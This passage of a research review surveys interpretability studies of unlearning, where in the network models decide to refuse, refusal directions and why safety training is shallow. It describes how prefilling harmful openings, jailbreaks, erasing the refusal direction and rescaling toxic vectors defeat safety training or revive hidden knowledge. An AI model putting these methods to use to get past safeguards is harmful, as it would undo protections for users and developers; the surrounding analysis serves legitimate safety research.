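However, "Paris" appeared just before the final token of the prompt, and "forgot" appeared at the final token. Each position has its own residual stream, so these readings don't show the last layer replacing "Paris" with "forgot" in the same vector.

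Takashiro and colleagues also measured how consistently the answer was the top token across layers. Each range below covers two datasets and includes questions both similar to and different from the training questions.

| Weights trained | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.03–0.34 | 0.02–0.35 |
| All weights | 0.04–0.36 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Last layer only | 0.00 | 0.00–0.05 |

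Their formula counts the layers at which the answer ranks first, but the low values suggest that they divided this count by the number of layers. If so, the answer ranked first at 2% to 42% of layers in the first two rows. If not, it ranked first at less than one layer per question on average. Either way, the values don't support the claim that the answer persists throughout the middle and late layers.

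In the bottom row, only the last layer was trained, which leaves the vectors in all earlier layers unchanged. The near-zero score therefore implies that the original models seldom ranked the answer first in those layers. The answers in the other two rows probably became visible through training, which taught the models to reply with a bare answer instead of a full sentence.

Training the last layer alone can still produce most of the forgetting. Llama 2 7B trained this way correctly output "forgot" for 80% of questions similar to its training data, compared with 95% with LoRA. But it was much less selective, answering only 45% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 85% with LoRA.

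This kind of forgetting could not have deleted the fact, because training still requires the model to answer "Paris" whenever the markers enclose something else.

### What fine-tuning changes when it is meant to erase

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied methods intended to remove knowledge permanently. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B to unlearn well-known concepts such as Harry Potter, and asked which part of the network had changed the answers. An MLP's output is a weighted sum,

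output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where the value vectors v are fixed weights and the coefficients m depend on the prompt. If value vectors store facts, deleting a fact should mean changing them. If fine-tuning only changes the coefficients, the fact may stay in place but go unused.

Hong and colleagues restored one ingredient at a time from the original model, usually in groups of five neighbouring layers, and measured

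recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

The error is the average squared difference from the original model's logits over the next 30 tokens. If restoring an ingredient reduces the error from 5 to 1, recovery is 0.8.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, at any depth | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs alone | Up to about 0.08 in Llama 2 and 0.2 in OLMo |
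| MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |

The first row is strong evidence that these methods don't work by rewriting value vectors. The last row is much weaker evidence that the fact is still available inside the unlearned model. The restored coefficients come from the original model after it has recalled the answer, and Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of them per layer at every token, which is more than enough to carry that answer into the unlearned model. Restoring them could therefore bring the answer back even if the unlearned model could no longer retrieve it. The recovery score also covers all the logits, so it reflects changes in style as well as lost facts.

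The more the methods changed the models' answers about the target concept, the more they also changed answers to unrelated questions. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a general change in how the models retrieve knowledge.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) suggests why training can hide a feature without removing it. In its toy model, several features share the same few dimensions, so deleting one could damage the others. Training can instead lower that feature's output by changing its bias, a constant added just before the output. The scores can still separate inputs that contain the feature from inputs that don't, so this is a readout failure, like that of the model that always answered "YES". Changing only that bias recovered the feature in the toy model.

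Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for the same distinction in two-layer networks, where researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. This isn't yet possible in large models, which may behave differently.

### Is a fact gone if no layer shows it?

A method can also block a fact so early that later layers show little sign of it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) compares three unlearning methods on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

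| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% |
| After SimNPO | 46.0% |
| After RMU | 30.3% |
| After ELM | 24.2% |

RMU changes only three adjacent layers, early in the network. When the later layers received the original model's activations for the whole question, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The later layers could still answer, but RMU had stopped them from receiving usable input. Restoring the activations at only the last few tokens made no difference for RMU or ELM, presumably because later attention layers still read the altered activations at earlier tokens. For RMU, this suggests that the edit prevents the model from computing the answer, rather than causing late layers to override it.

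These tests use activations from the original model, so they share the weakness of Hong and colleagues' experiment. A further test in *Representational Inertia* avoids this by shifting the unlearned model's activations in the same direction for every question. This recovered only part of the knowledge, and the amount depended on the method.

Even if probes detect no trace of a fact at any layer, the fact may therefore still be in the weights. Probes read activations, and an early block can keep the fact out of them. To support a claim of deletion, researchers would also need to show that modest changes to the prompt, activations or weights don't bring the fact back.

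The token position where a lens is applied also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors and no longer named them when asked. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer sentence but left out the name, the model usually completed it correctly, with a leakage score of about 0.9. Unlearning had mainly blocked the opening of the answer. Applying a lens at the end of the question would test for the name at a position where even the original model would produce the opening words first.

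A method may pass all these tests by damaging the model. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the output before and after unlearning. They found that existing methods tended either to leave knowledge that returned when the prompt emphasized its keywords or to make general performance collapse.

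## At what depth does a model decide to refuse?

A model's refusal of a harmful request mostly develops in the middle of the network, and there is little evidence that it comes from late layers overriding an answer the model has already prepared. Signs that a request is harmful appear in the first few layers. The decision to refuse seems to form between about a third and four fifths of the way through, depending on the model and the method. The last layers then produce the opening words, though in at least one model they also push the output towards compliance.

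Developers add refusal to a model that already continues almost any text, so later layers might veto a helpful answer that earlier layers had begun. If so, a lens would show an opening such as "Sure" ranked first in the middle layers, then replaced by "I cannot" near the end.

To find where a model decides to refuse, researchers have to separate that decision from recognizing that a request is harmful and from producing the words of the refusal. These can happen at different layers, and detecting one may provide no evidence about the others.

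### Recognizing a harmful request

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from normal ones, using the vector at the prompt's last token. They did this at every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% within a few more layers. Base models gave about the same results as chat models, so models don't learn this distinction from safety training.

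Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, but the classifiers may have told harmful requests from normal ones by topic, vocabulary or style. The harmful requests came from three safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. The chance-level score before the first layer doesn't rule this out, because the vector at that point represents only the last token, and attention hasn't yet added information from the words of the request.

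A difference between prompts in early layers also need not affect whether the model refuses. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B the same messages as direct statements, as questions, and as questions followed by "Yes". A simple classifier told the three forms apart at all 64 layers, with at most one error in 324 prompts. The model's tendency to refuse became readable much later, at layer 31 (48% of depth), where a direction fitted to separate refused prompts from answered ones first passed an AUROC of 0.95.

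Another measure places even the recognition of harm in the middle layers. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a small group of consecutive middle layers, the "safety layers", as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) explains how they found them. They compared the model's vectors for the two kinds of request by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. They then refined the boundaries by scaling candidate layers and checking how this affected refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

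*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison with pairs of requests. In the lower layers, a normal and a harmful request were about as similar as two normal ones. From the middle layers, the gap between the two kinds of pair widened rapidly, then levelled off. The paper concludes that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues.

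The two measurements are compatible because a classifier can use a difference too small to change the angle between the vectors much. Suppose every normal request has the vector (10, 0) and every harmful one has (10, 1). A classifier that uses the second entry is always right, yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.995. If later layers raise the second entry to 10 for harmful requests, the similarity drops to 0.71. Early layers may therefore contain the information, and the middle layers may amplify it until it makes up a large part of the vector.

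### From a coarse reaction to a refusal

Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama 2 7B Chat. The early layers gave meaningless tokens. At around layers 16 to 24, or half to three quarters of the way through the model, harmful requests produced negative-sounding words and normal requests produced positive-sounding ones. The remaining layers turned these into the first words of a refusal or an answer. The base model tended to produce neutral words such as "answer" for both kinds of request.

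In a veto, a compliant opening would lead before the refusal did. Instead, the negative reaction came first, and the late change from a negative word to the start of a refusal resembles the conversion of "dog" into "perro". However, the readings summarize hundreds of prompts, so a compliant opening could have led for a few layers in a minority of them.

To see whether this coarse reaction matters for safety, Zhou and colleagues measured how uniform it was across harmful prompts. They took the five tokens that appeared most often among a layer's top five and averaged the share of prompts on which each appeared:

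consistency = (1/5) Σ (prompts with token t in the top five) / (all prompts)

Llama 2 13B Chat had an average consistency score of 0.81 over eight middle layers and complied with 1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Vicuna 7B scored 0.25 and complied with 65%. Across seven chat models, consistency correlated at −0.81 with compliance on jailbreaks and at −0.52 with compliance on plain harmful requests. Seven models are too few for the weaker correlation to mean much, and the models also differ in many other ways.

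The classifiers could still tell jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and normal requests apart in the early layers, but jailbreaks made the words in the middle layers ambiguous. The failure therefore seems to lie between recognizing harm and choosing to refuse. However, jailbreaks often have a distinctive format, which a classifier could detect without detecting harm.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the choice itself. They averaged a layer's vectors over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

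r = mean(h, harmful requests) − mean(h, harmless requests)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Erasing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These interventions show that the model uses the direction, which a classifier's accuracy alone cannot show.

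| Model | Layer of the direction | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
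| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% |

Nine of the 13 directions come from layers between 44% and 65% of depth. The table is weaker evidence than it looks about where the choice happens, because Arditi and colleagues left the last fifth of the layers out of their search. They also selected the direction that worked best, and directions from neighbouring layers may have worked nearly as well. *Risk and Refusal*, an October 2026 study, took its direction from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with layer 12 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Finally, Arditi and colleagues erased the direction throughout the network, so the erasure's success doesn't single out the layer that supplied the direction.

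Refusal also involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone consists of all the vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

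where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. The λ's can't be negative because a negative one would work against refusal. The difference of means is therefore one usable direction among many, and it seems to carry some unrelated content too. Intervening on it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, and the optimized directions reduced that damage by 40% on average.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found refusal directions that are independent, in that intervening on one doesn't change the other's activity in later layers. This is a stricter condition than being at right angles, because later layers can mix perpendicular directions. If several independent mechanisms can each produce a refusal, there may be no single layer that determines whether the model refuses. The paper's main comparison used the same layers as the difference-of-means method, so it adds no separate evidence about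 depth.

Refusals made for different reasons also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that those based on safety and content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals due to lack of ability or an unclear request. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that a shared core of features produces refusal and further features shape its style.

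### Judging harm without refusing

A model can refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful, or fail to refuse one that it does. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, describe this result as placing the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the chat-format tokens that follow it.

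Zhao and colleagues shifted the model's vectors along a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction and asked it whether the request was harmful. "Certainly" meant yes and "No" meant no, so that a general tendency to refuse would not be mistaken for a judgement of harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction led models to judge harmless requests harmful, while shifting along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgement. The researchers add that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) also treats judging harm and refusing as separable, and proposes training that ties them together.

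The connection can be weak when requests are translated. Ifebi and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed to refuse about 8% of the translated requests in the languages with the most training data, and over 70% in those with less. In all but the least represented languages, probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards.

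Ifebi and colleagues explain that the vector for such a request doesn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to pass the threshold for refusing. In this account, no refusal forms, so later layers have none to override. This resembles a readout failure, except that the threshold lies inside the network. The harmful and harmless prompts matched in length and structure but differed in their key words, so the probes may have detected those words rather than the model's judgement that a request was harmful.

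### Which weights carry refusal?

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which weights carry the effects of safety training. They used two pairs of models with the same architecture, where only one model in each pair had safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many test prompts the other model then refused. They tested only prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered before the copying.

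The largest test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on a 28-layer pair, RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| MLPs in layers 20–23 | 11 | 0 |

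MLPs clearly mattered more than attention, and the result was the same in the second pair, which is based on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues added MLPs in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that restored the most refusals, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches. Counting from 1, these are layers 9 to 12, or 32% to 43% of depth in the first pair and 28% to 38% in the second.

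But that block alone restored only 13 refusals out of 100, barely more than a block far later in the network. In the Llama pair, it restored at most 2 out of 30, and on one benchmark no single block restored any, so a tie-break decided which block ranked first. In the first pair, the second half of the network restored more refusals than the first half. But in the Llama pair, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 out of 30 on three benchmarks, and the second half restored 0, 2 and 0.

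The blocks also interact. Six of the seven MLP blocks in the first pair produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61. Layers 8 to 11 seem to contribute to refusal in both pairs, but, as with knowledge editing, that doesn't show that refusal is located there.

### When the choice reaches the end of the prompt

Xu and colleagues (November 2026) give a later depth. They found 13 messages that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused as direct statements but not as questions followed by "Yes", although both versions endorse the same claim. At each of the 64 layers, they copied the vectors at the last two positions of the refused version into the run on the other version and measured how much of the difference in first-token logits this removed.

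| Layer | Relative depth | Median share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | Up to 38% | 0.03 or less |
| 33 | 52% | 0.13 |
| 37 | 58% | 0.40 |
| 48 | 75% | 0.60 |
| 51–60 | 80–94% | 0.87–0.89 |

As in the peer-pressure experiments, an early replacement probably fails because later layers attend to the original prompt again. The sweep therefore shows the depth by which the information behind the refusal has reached the end of the prompt, mainly between half and four fifths of the way through the model. Earlier tokens may hold that information at shallower layers.

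The plateau is evidence against a late veto in these cases. Once the vectors from the refused prompt are in place at layer 51, the remaining layers mostly preserve their effect, even though those layers can still attend to a prompt that the model would have answered. The sweep measured only the first token, but in a separate test at layer 52, Xu and colleagues replaced the last 21 positions and the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. All of these were borderline messages whose outcome depended on wording, so the model might decide to refuse a plainly dangerous request at an earlier layer.

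Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, took the opposite approach and made a model treat requests as more harmful. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, on harmful requests that it had answered. They added the model's own harmfulness direction at one layer at a time, at every step of its reply. This produced refusals in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13%. They infer that the model commits to refusing or complying at around layers 11 to 12, which is 63% to 68% of its depth when layers are counted from 1.

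| Finding | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests become separable (Zhou and colleagues) | Five families, 7–70B | First few layers |
| Most effective block of MLP weights (Zong and colleagues) | Two pairs, 7–8B | 28–43% |
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | 13 chat models | 26–78% |
| Negative words appear (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 50–75% |
| Steering towards harmfulness loses force (Kompella and Mahajan) | Sarvam-30B | 63–68% |
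| Inserted vectors reach most of their effect (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 80% |

The reported depths differ partly because the methods detect different things. Changing weights has an effect where a signal begins to form, while inserting vectors at the end of the prompt works only after earlier layers have carried that signal there. Together, the results fit a decision to refuse that builds up over the middle half of the network rather than in a single layer, but no group has applied all these methods to the same model.

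### A last layer that pushes towards complying

Attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B can still shift the model from refusing to answering. Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each component of that layer contributed to the logit of a refusal token. The feedforward part, a mixture of many small expert networks, added 9.5, and attention subtracted 8.9. When they halved the attention's output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. It wrongly refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests, and it became slightly worse at predicting general text. They found a similar opposition in Qwen3-30B-A3B, between the last layer and an attention layer at about 85% of depth.

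This is better evidence than attribution alone, because weakening the component in a running model changed the replies. But Kompella and Mahajan don't show that refusal was the leading output before the last layer's attention acted, which an override would require. The attention may be an ordinary counterweight, like those Ahmad and colleagues found. Altering the few heads that seemed most responsible had no effect, so the opposition is probably spread across the layer.

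Depth within one pass also only partly explains refusal in a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before replying. A single push along the harmfulness direction at layer 10 raised the refusal token's log probability by 1.7 at that layer, but the gain was gone by the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the refusal develops over many generated tokens. The test is hard to interpret because the final log probability was about −38 even without the push, so the model had almost no chance of writing the refusal token at that point, whether or not it had decided to refuse.

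### When the default is to decline

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer, and here an override could turn a refusal into an answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a default "cannot answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that switches off when the model recognizes a familiar name. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that Ferrando and others had already found features for known names that suppress refusals in Gemma 2. The mechanism could also explain some invented answers, if recognizing a name switches off the default even when the model doesn't know the fact requested.

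The existence of the circuit doesn't establish a late override, because a familiar name could switch off the default before declining was ever ahead.

In Kazei's experiments on 784 factual questions, a probe that separated Qwen3 1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers improved steadily with depth and peaked at the last of 28 layers, with an AUROC of 0.94. It beat the best prediction from the question's text by 7.4 percentage points. The peak doesn't show at what depth the model decides to refuse, because a last-layer probe can succeed by detecting which word comes next.

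A model can also produce the opening words of a refusal without refusing. Kazei pushed late-layer vectors towards refusal until the model began every reply with a typical refusal opening. Only about a third of those replies went on to decline, and the rest returned to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing any vector led to refusals at the same rate.

A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers. The test found no evidence that the refusals had been suppressing correct answers, but it was unlikely to find any, because every question the model had declined was about events after its training data ended. On questions about earlier facts, even obscure ones, the model invented answers instead of declining. Kazei therefore treats attempting an answer as this model's default, whereas Anthropic described declining as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

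## Is safety training shallow in layers as well as in tokens?

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, at least in the chat models that researchers have compared with their base versions. There is little evidence that it changes only a few layers. Writers use "shallow alignment" for both shallowness in tokens and shallowness in layers, but the second matters more for late overrides. If training left the early and middle layers alone and added a correction near the output, a refusal would often be a late override.

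### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave the same text to both versions of each model. At each position k in the answer, they measured the KL divergence between the two predictions:

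D(k) = KL( trained(next token | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(next token | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the instruction and the y's are the answer's tokens so far. The divergence between the trained model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model predicts nearly the same continuation as the base model.

Suppose the base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9. Training could lower the first probability to 0.001 without changing the second. The chance of a complete harmful answer then falls from 0.72 to 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if someone else supplies the opening, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.9.

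Low divergence at one position is weak evidence by itself, because any two models will agree on the next token in the middle of a fixed phrase. The models' behaviour is more convincing. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama 2 7B Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with zero without prefilling.

Prefilling the start of a refusal makes a base model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining has already taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the opening likely. The chat models do rely on stock openings. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, began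 with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions.

To extend the effect further into the reply, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the target reply started with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After training, the model diverged more from the base model at later token positions and gave harmful replies less often.

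| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general quality fell only slightly, with its win rate against a reference model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. All the prefilled openings in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training, so the table doesn't show whether the model had learned to stop at any point in a response.

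### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contains no late refusals. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. RLHF trains the model on its own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights. If a model gives the target token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's logit with strength 1 − p. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, but each later word 0.95 once the refusal has started. The push is then 0.95 on the first word and 0.05 on each later one. Lyu and colleagues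 prove a general version for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The proof covers the start of training and assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point.

That assumption holds only loosely. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, then settled at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why the opening changes most, but not why later positions change so little.

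*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the imbalance to token position, because later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients. Qi and colleagues' recovery training fits Lyu's explanation better. A refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is very unlikely under the base model, so it should produce a large gradient wherever it occurs, and 256 such examples were enough to change the model's behaviour well into a reply.

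Lyu and colleagues also argue that token depth is only part of the problem. A model that tends to continue whatever it has started could turn to harmful text at any point, even after a long refusal, so it has to learn to recover throughout the reply.

### Harm remains readable deep into a reply

A model that continues a harmful answer may still carry a clear signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found this signal by interrupting a reply with the assistant header, the short sequence of special tokens that normally marks the start of the model's turn.

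Linear probes were trained to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, with the conversations truncated every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into the reply. Probes on the inserted header reached more than 99.5% accuracy in models from several families. Probes on the last token of the reply did clearly worse at every layer. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a two-dimensional projection of the header's vectors separated the two groups better as the reply grew longer, while the vectors of the last reply token became more mixed.

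The probes might have learned to tell the two datasets apart rather than to detect harm, since most of the harmless conversations probably differed from the harmful ones in topic and style. But the probes also flagged nearly all the harmful replies on four other benchmarks, up to 2,500 tokens in, and rarely flagged answers to mathematics, coding and knowledge questions.

Behaviour is further evidence that the signal is usable. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 100 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests. When they inserted the header again, it refused more than 95%, even after 500 prefilled tokens. The weights were the same in both cases, so whatever produces refusals was still available, but the ordinary continuation did not activate it.

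The probes suggest that the evidence of harm is spread over earlier tokens, and that attention heads at the header gather it while those at an ordinary reply token mostly don't. This doesn't look like a late override, in which a refusal would score highest in the middle layers at the last reply token and then lose its lead in later layers. But the probes measure harm rather than the score of a refusal, so they can't rule out an override completely.

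Zhang and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' recovery training on longer harmful openings. After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four benchmarks, while the recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. This understates the improvement, though refusal does weaken as the opening gets longer. They counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that drifted into harmless text without refusing would count as a failure.

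### Does token shallowness still hold?

Newer models can still fail to refuse after a short harmful opening. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The token-by-token measurements from 2026 mostly concern new training methods, so they show that shallowness can be avoided but don't establish how common it still is.

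In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the DPO loss and changed only how training proceeded. They sorted the training pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages, and at each new stage measured the model's changes against the previous stage's model instead of the original. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, this extended the training's effect beyond the first few tokens and lowered the success rates of five jailbreak attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with standard DPO. Since the data and the basic loss were the same, neither makes token shallowness unavoidable. However, other developers had already removed the built-in refusals from the starting models, so the experiment doesn't measure the depth of a commercial developer's safety training.

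Models that reason before they reply can show a different pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training that works through the model's written reasoning. It reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on general tasks. The sustained divergence doesn't show that every token contributes to safety, because new wording in the reasoning would also raise it.

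Training can also move the peak in divergence to later tokens. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to assess the user's intent, write "comply" or "refuse", and only then reply. The divergence from the same model before this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Writing "refuse" into the decision line made the reply safe in every case, even before training. A few tokens therefore still determine what follows, although they need not be the first ones.

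### A wrapper over an old ability

Per-token measurements compare outputs, so they can't locate a change within the network. The classic case for shallowness in layers comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as it had learned to do before, and adding one.

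Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an intact ability. They often found it in the latter half of the model. When they used a low learning rate to fine-tune a model that counted a's to count b's instead, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Probes could still read the number of a's at successive layers much as they could before fine-tuning. The old ability suffered more when the learning rate was higher and the model had seldom counted b's during pretraining.

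They also took models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, and then trained them to include twists again. The control model had never seen a twist in pretraining.

| Model | Twists at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the first relearned much faster, which suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the ability in place. The other fine-tuning methods removed twists less completely.

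A wrapper in the later layers is the closest thing in this literature to a late override added by fine-tuning. But the letter task made a wrapper unusually likely, because adding one to an existing count always gave the right answer. Safety training offers no such simple rule for turning a harmful answer into a refusal. A probe can also read the number of a's without that number ever having been the favoured output.

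### Small changes in every layer

Training against toxic language gave a different result. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Before DPO training, some value vectors in the model's MLPs raised the scores of insults and swear words. The most toxic ones were in layers 12 to 19, roughly half to four fifths of the way through. An activation function scales each value vector according to how well the residual stream matches its key vector. DPO hardly changed the toxic keys and values, and every weight matrix and vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the residual stream shifted to match the toxic keys less well, so the toxic value vectors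 contributed less.

The shift came from many tiny changes in earlier MLPs. Most of the value vectors in those MLPs moved in the opposite direction to the shift. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually outputs a small negative number instead of zero because of the activation function, and this reverses the effect of the change in its value vector. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.02 along some direction, the residual stream moves by +0.002, so a thousand such neurons move it by 2.

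In a logit lens analysis of 295 prompts that had led the original model to a particular swear word, the MLP layers that used to raise the word's score now raised it far less. This resembles prevention more than a late override, because the score never rises as it did before and later layers have less to counteract.

Yet this widely distributed change was easy to reverse. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic key vectors by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted general text as well as before.

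Lee and colleagues suggest that the spread comes from a penalty in preference training that discourages large departures from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which might explain why Jain and colleagues found local wrappers. This is a conjecture, because the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and data. Training the same model on the same data with and without the penalty would test it.

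### Comparing models before and after post-training

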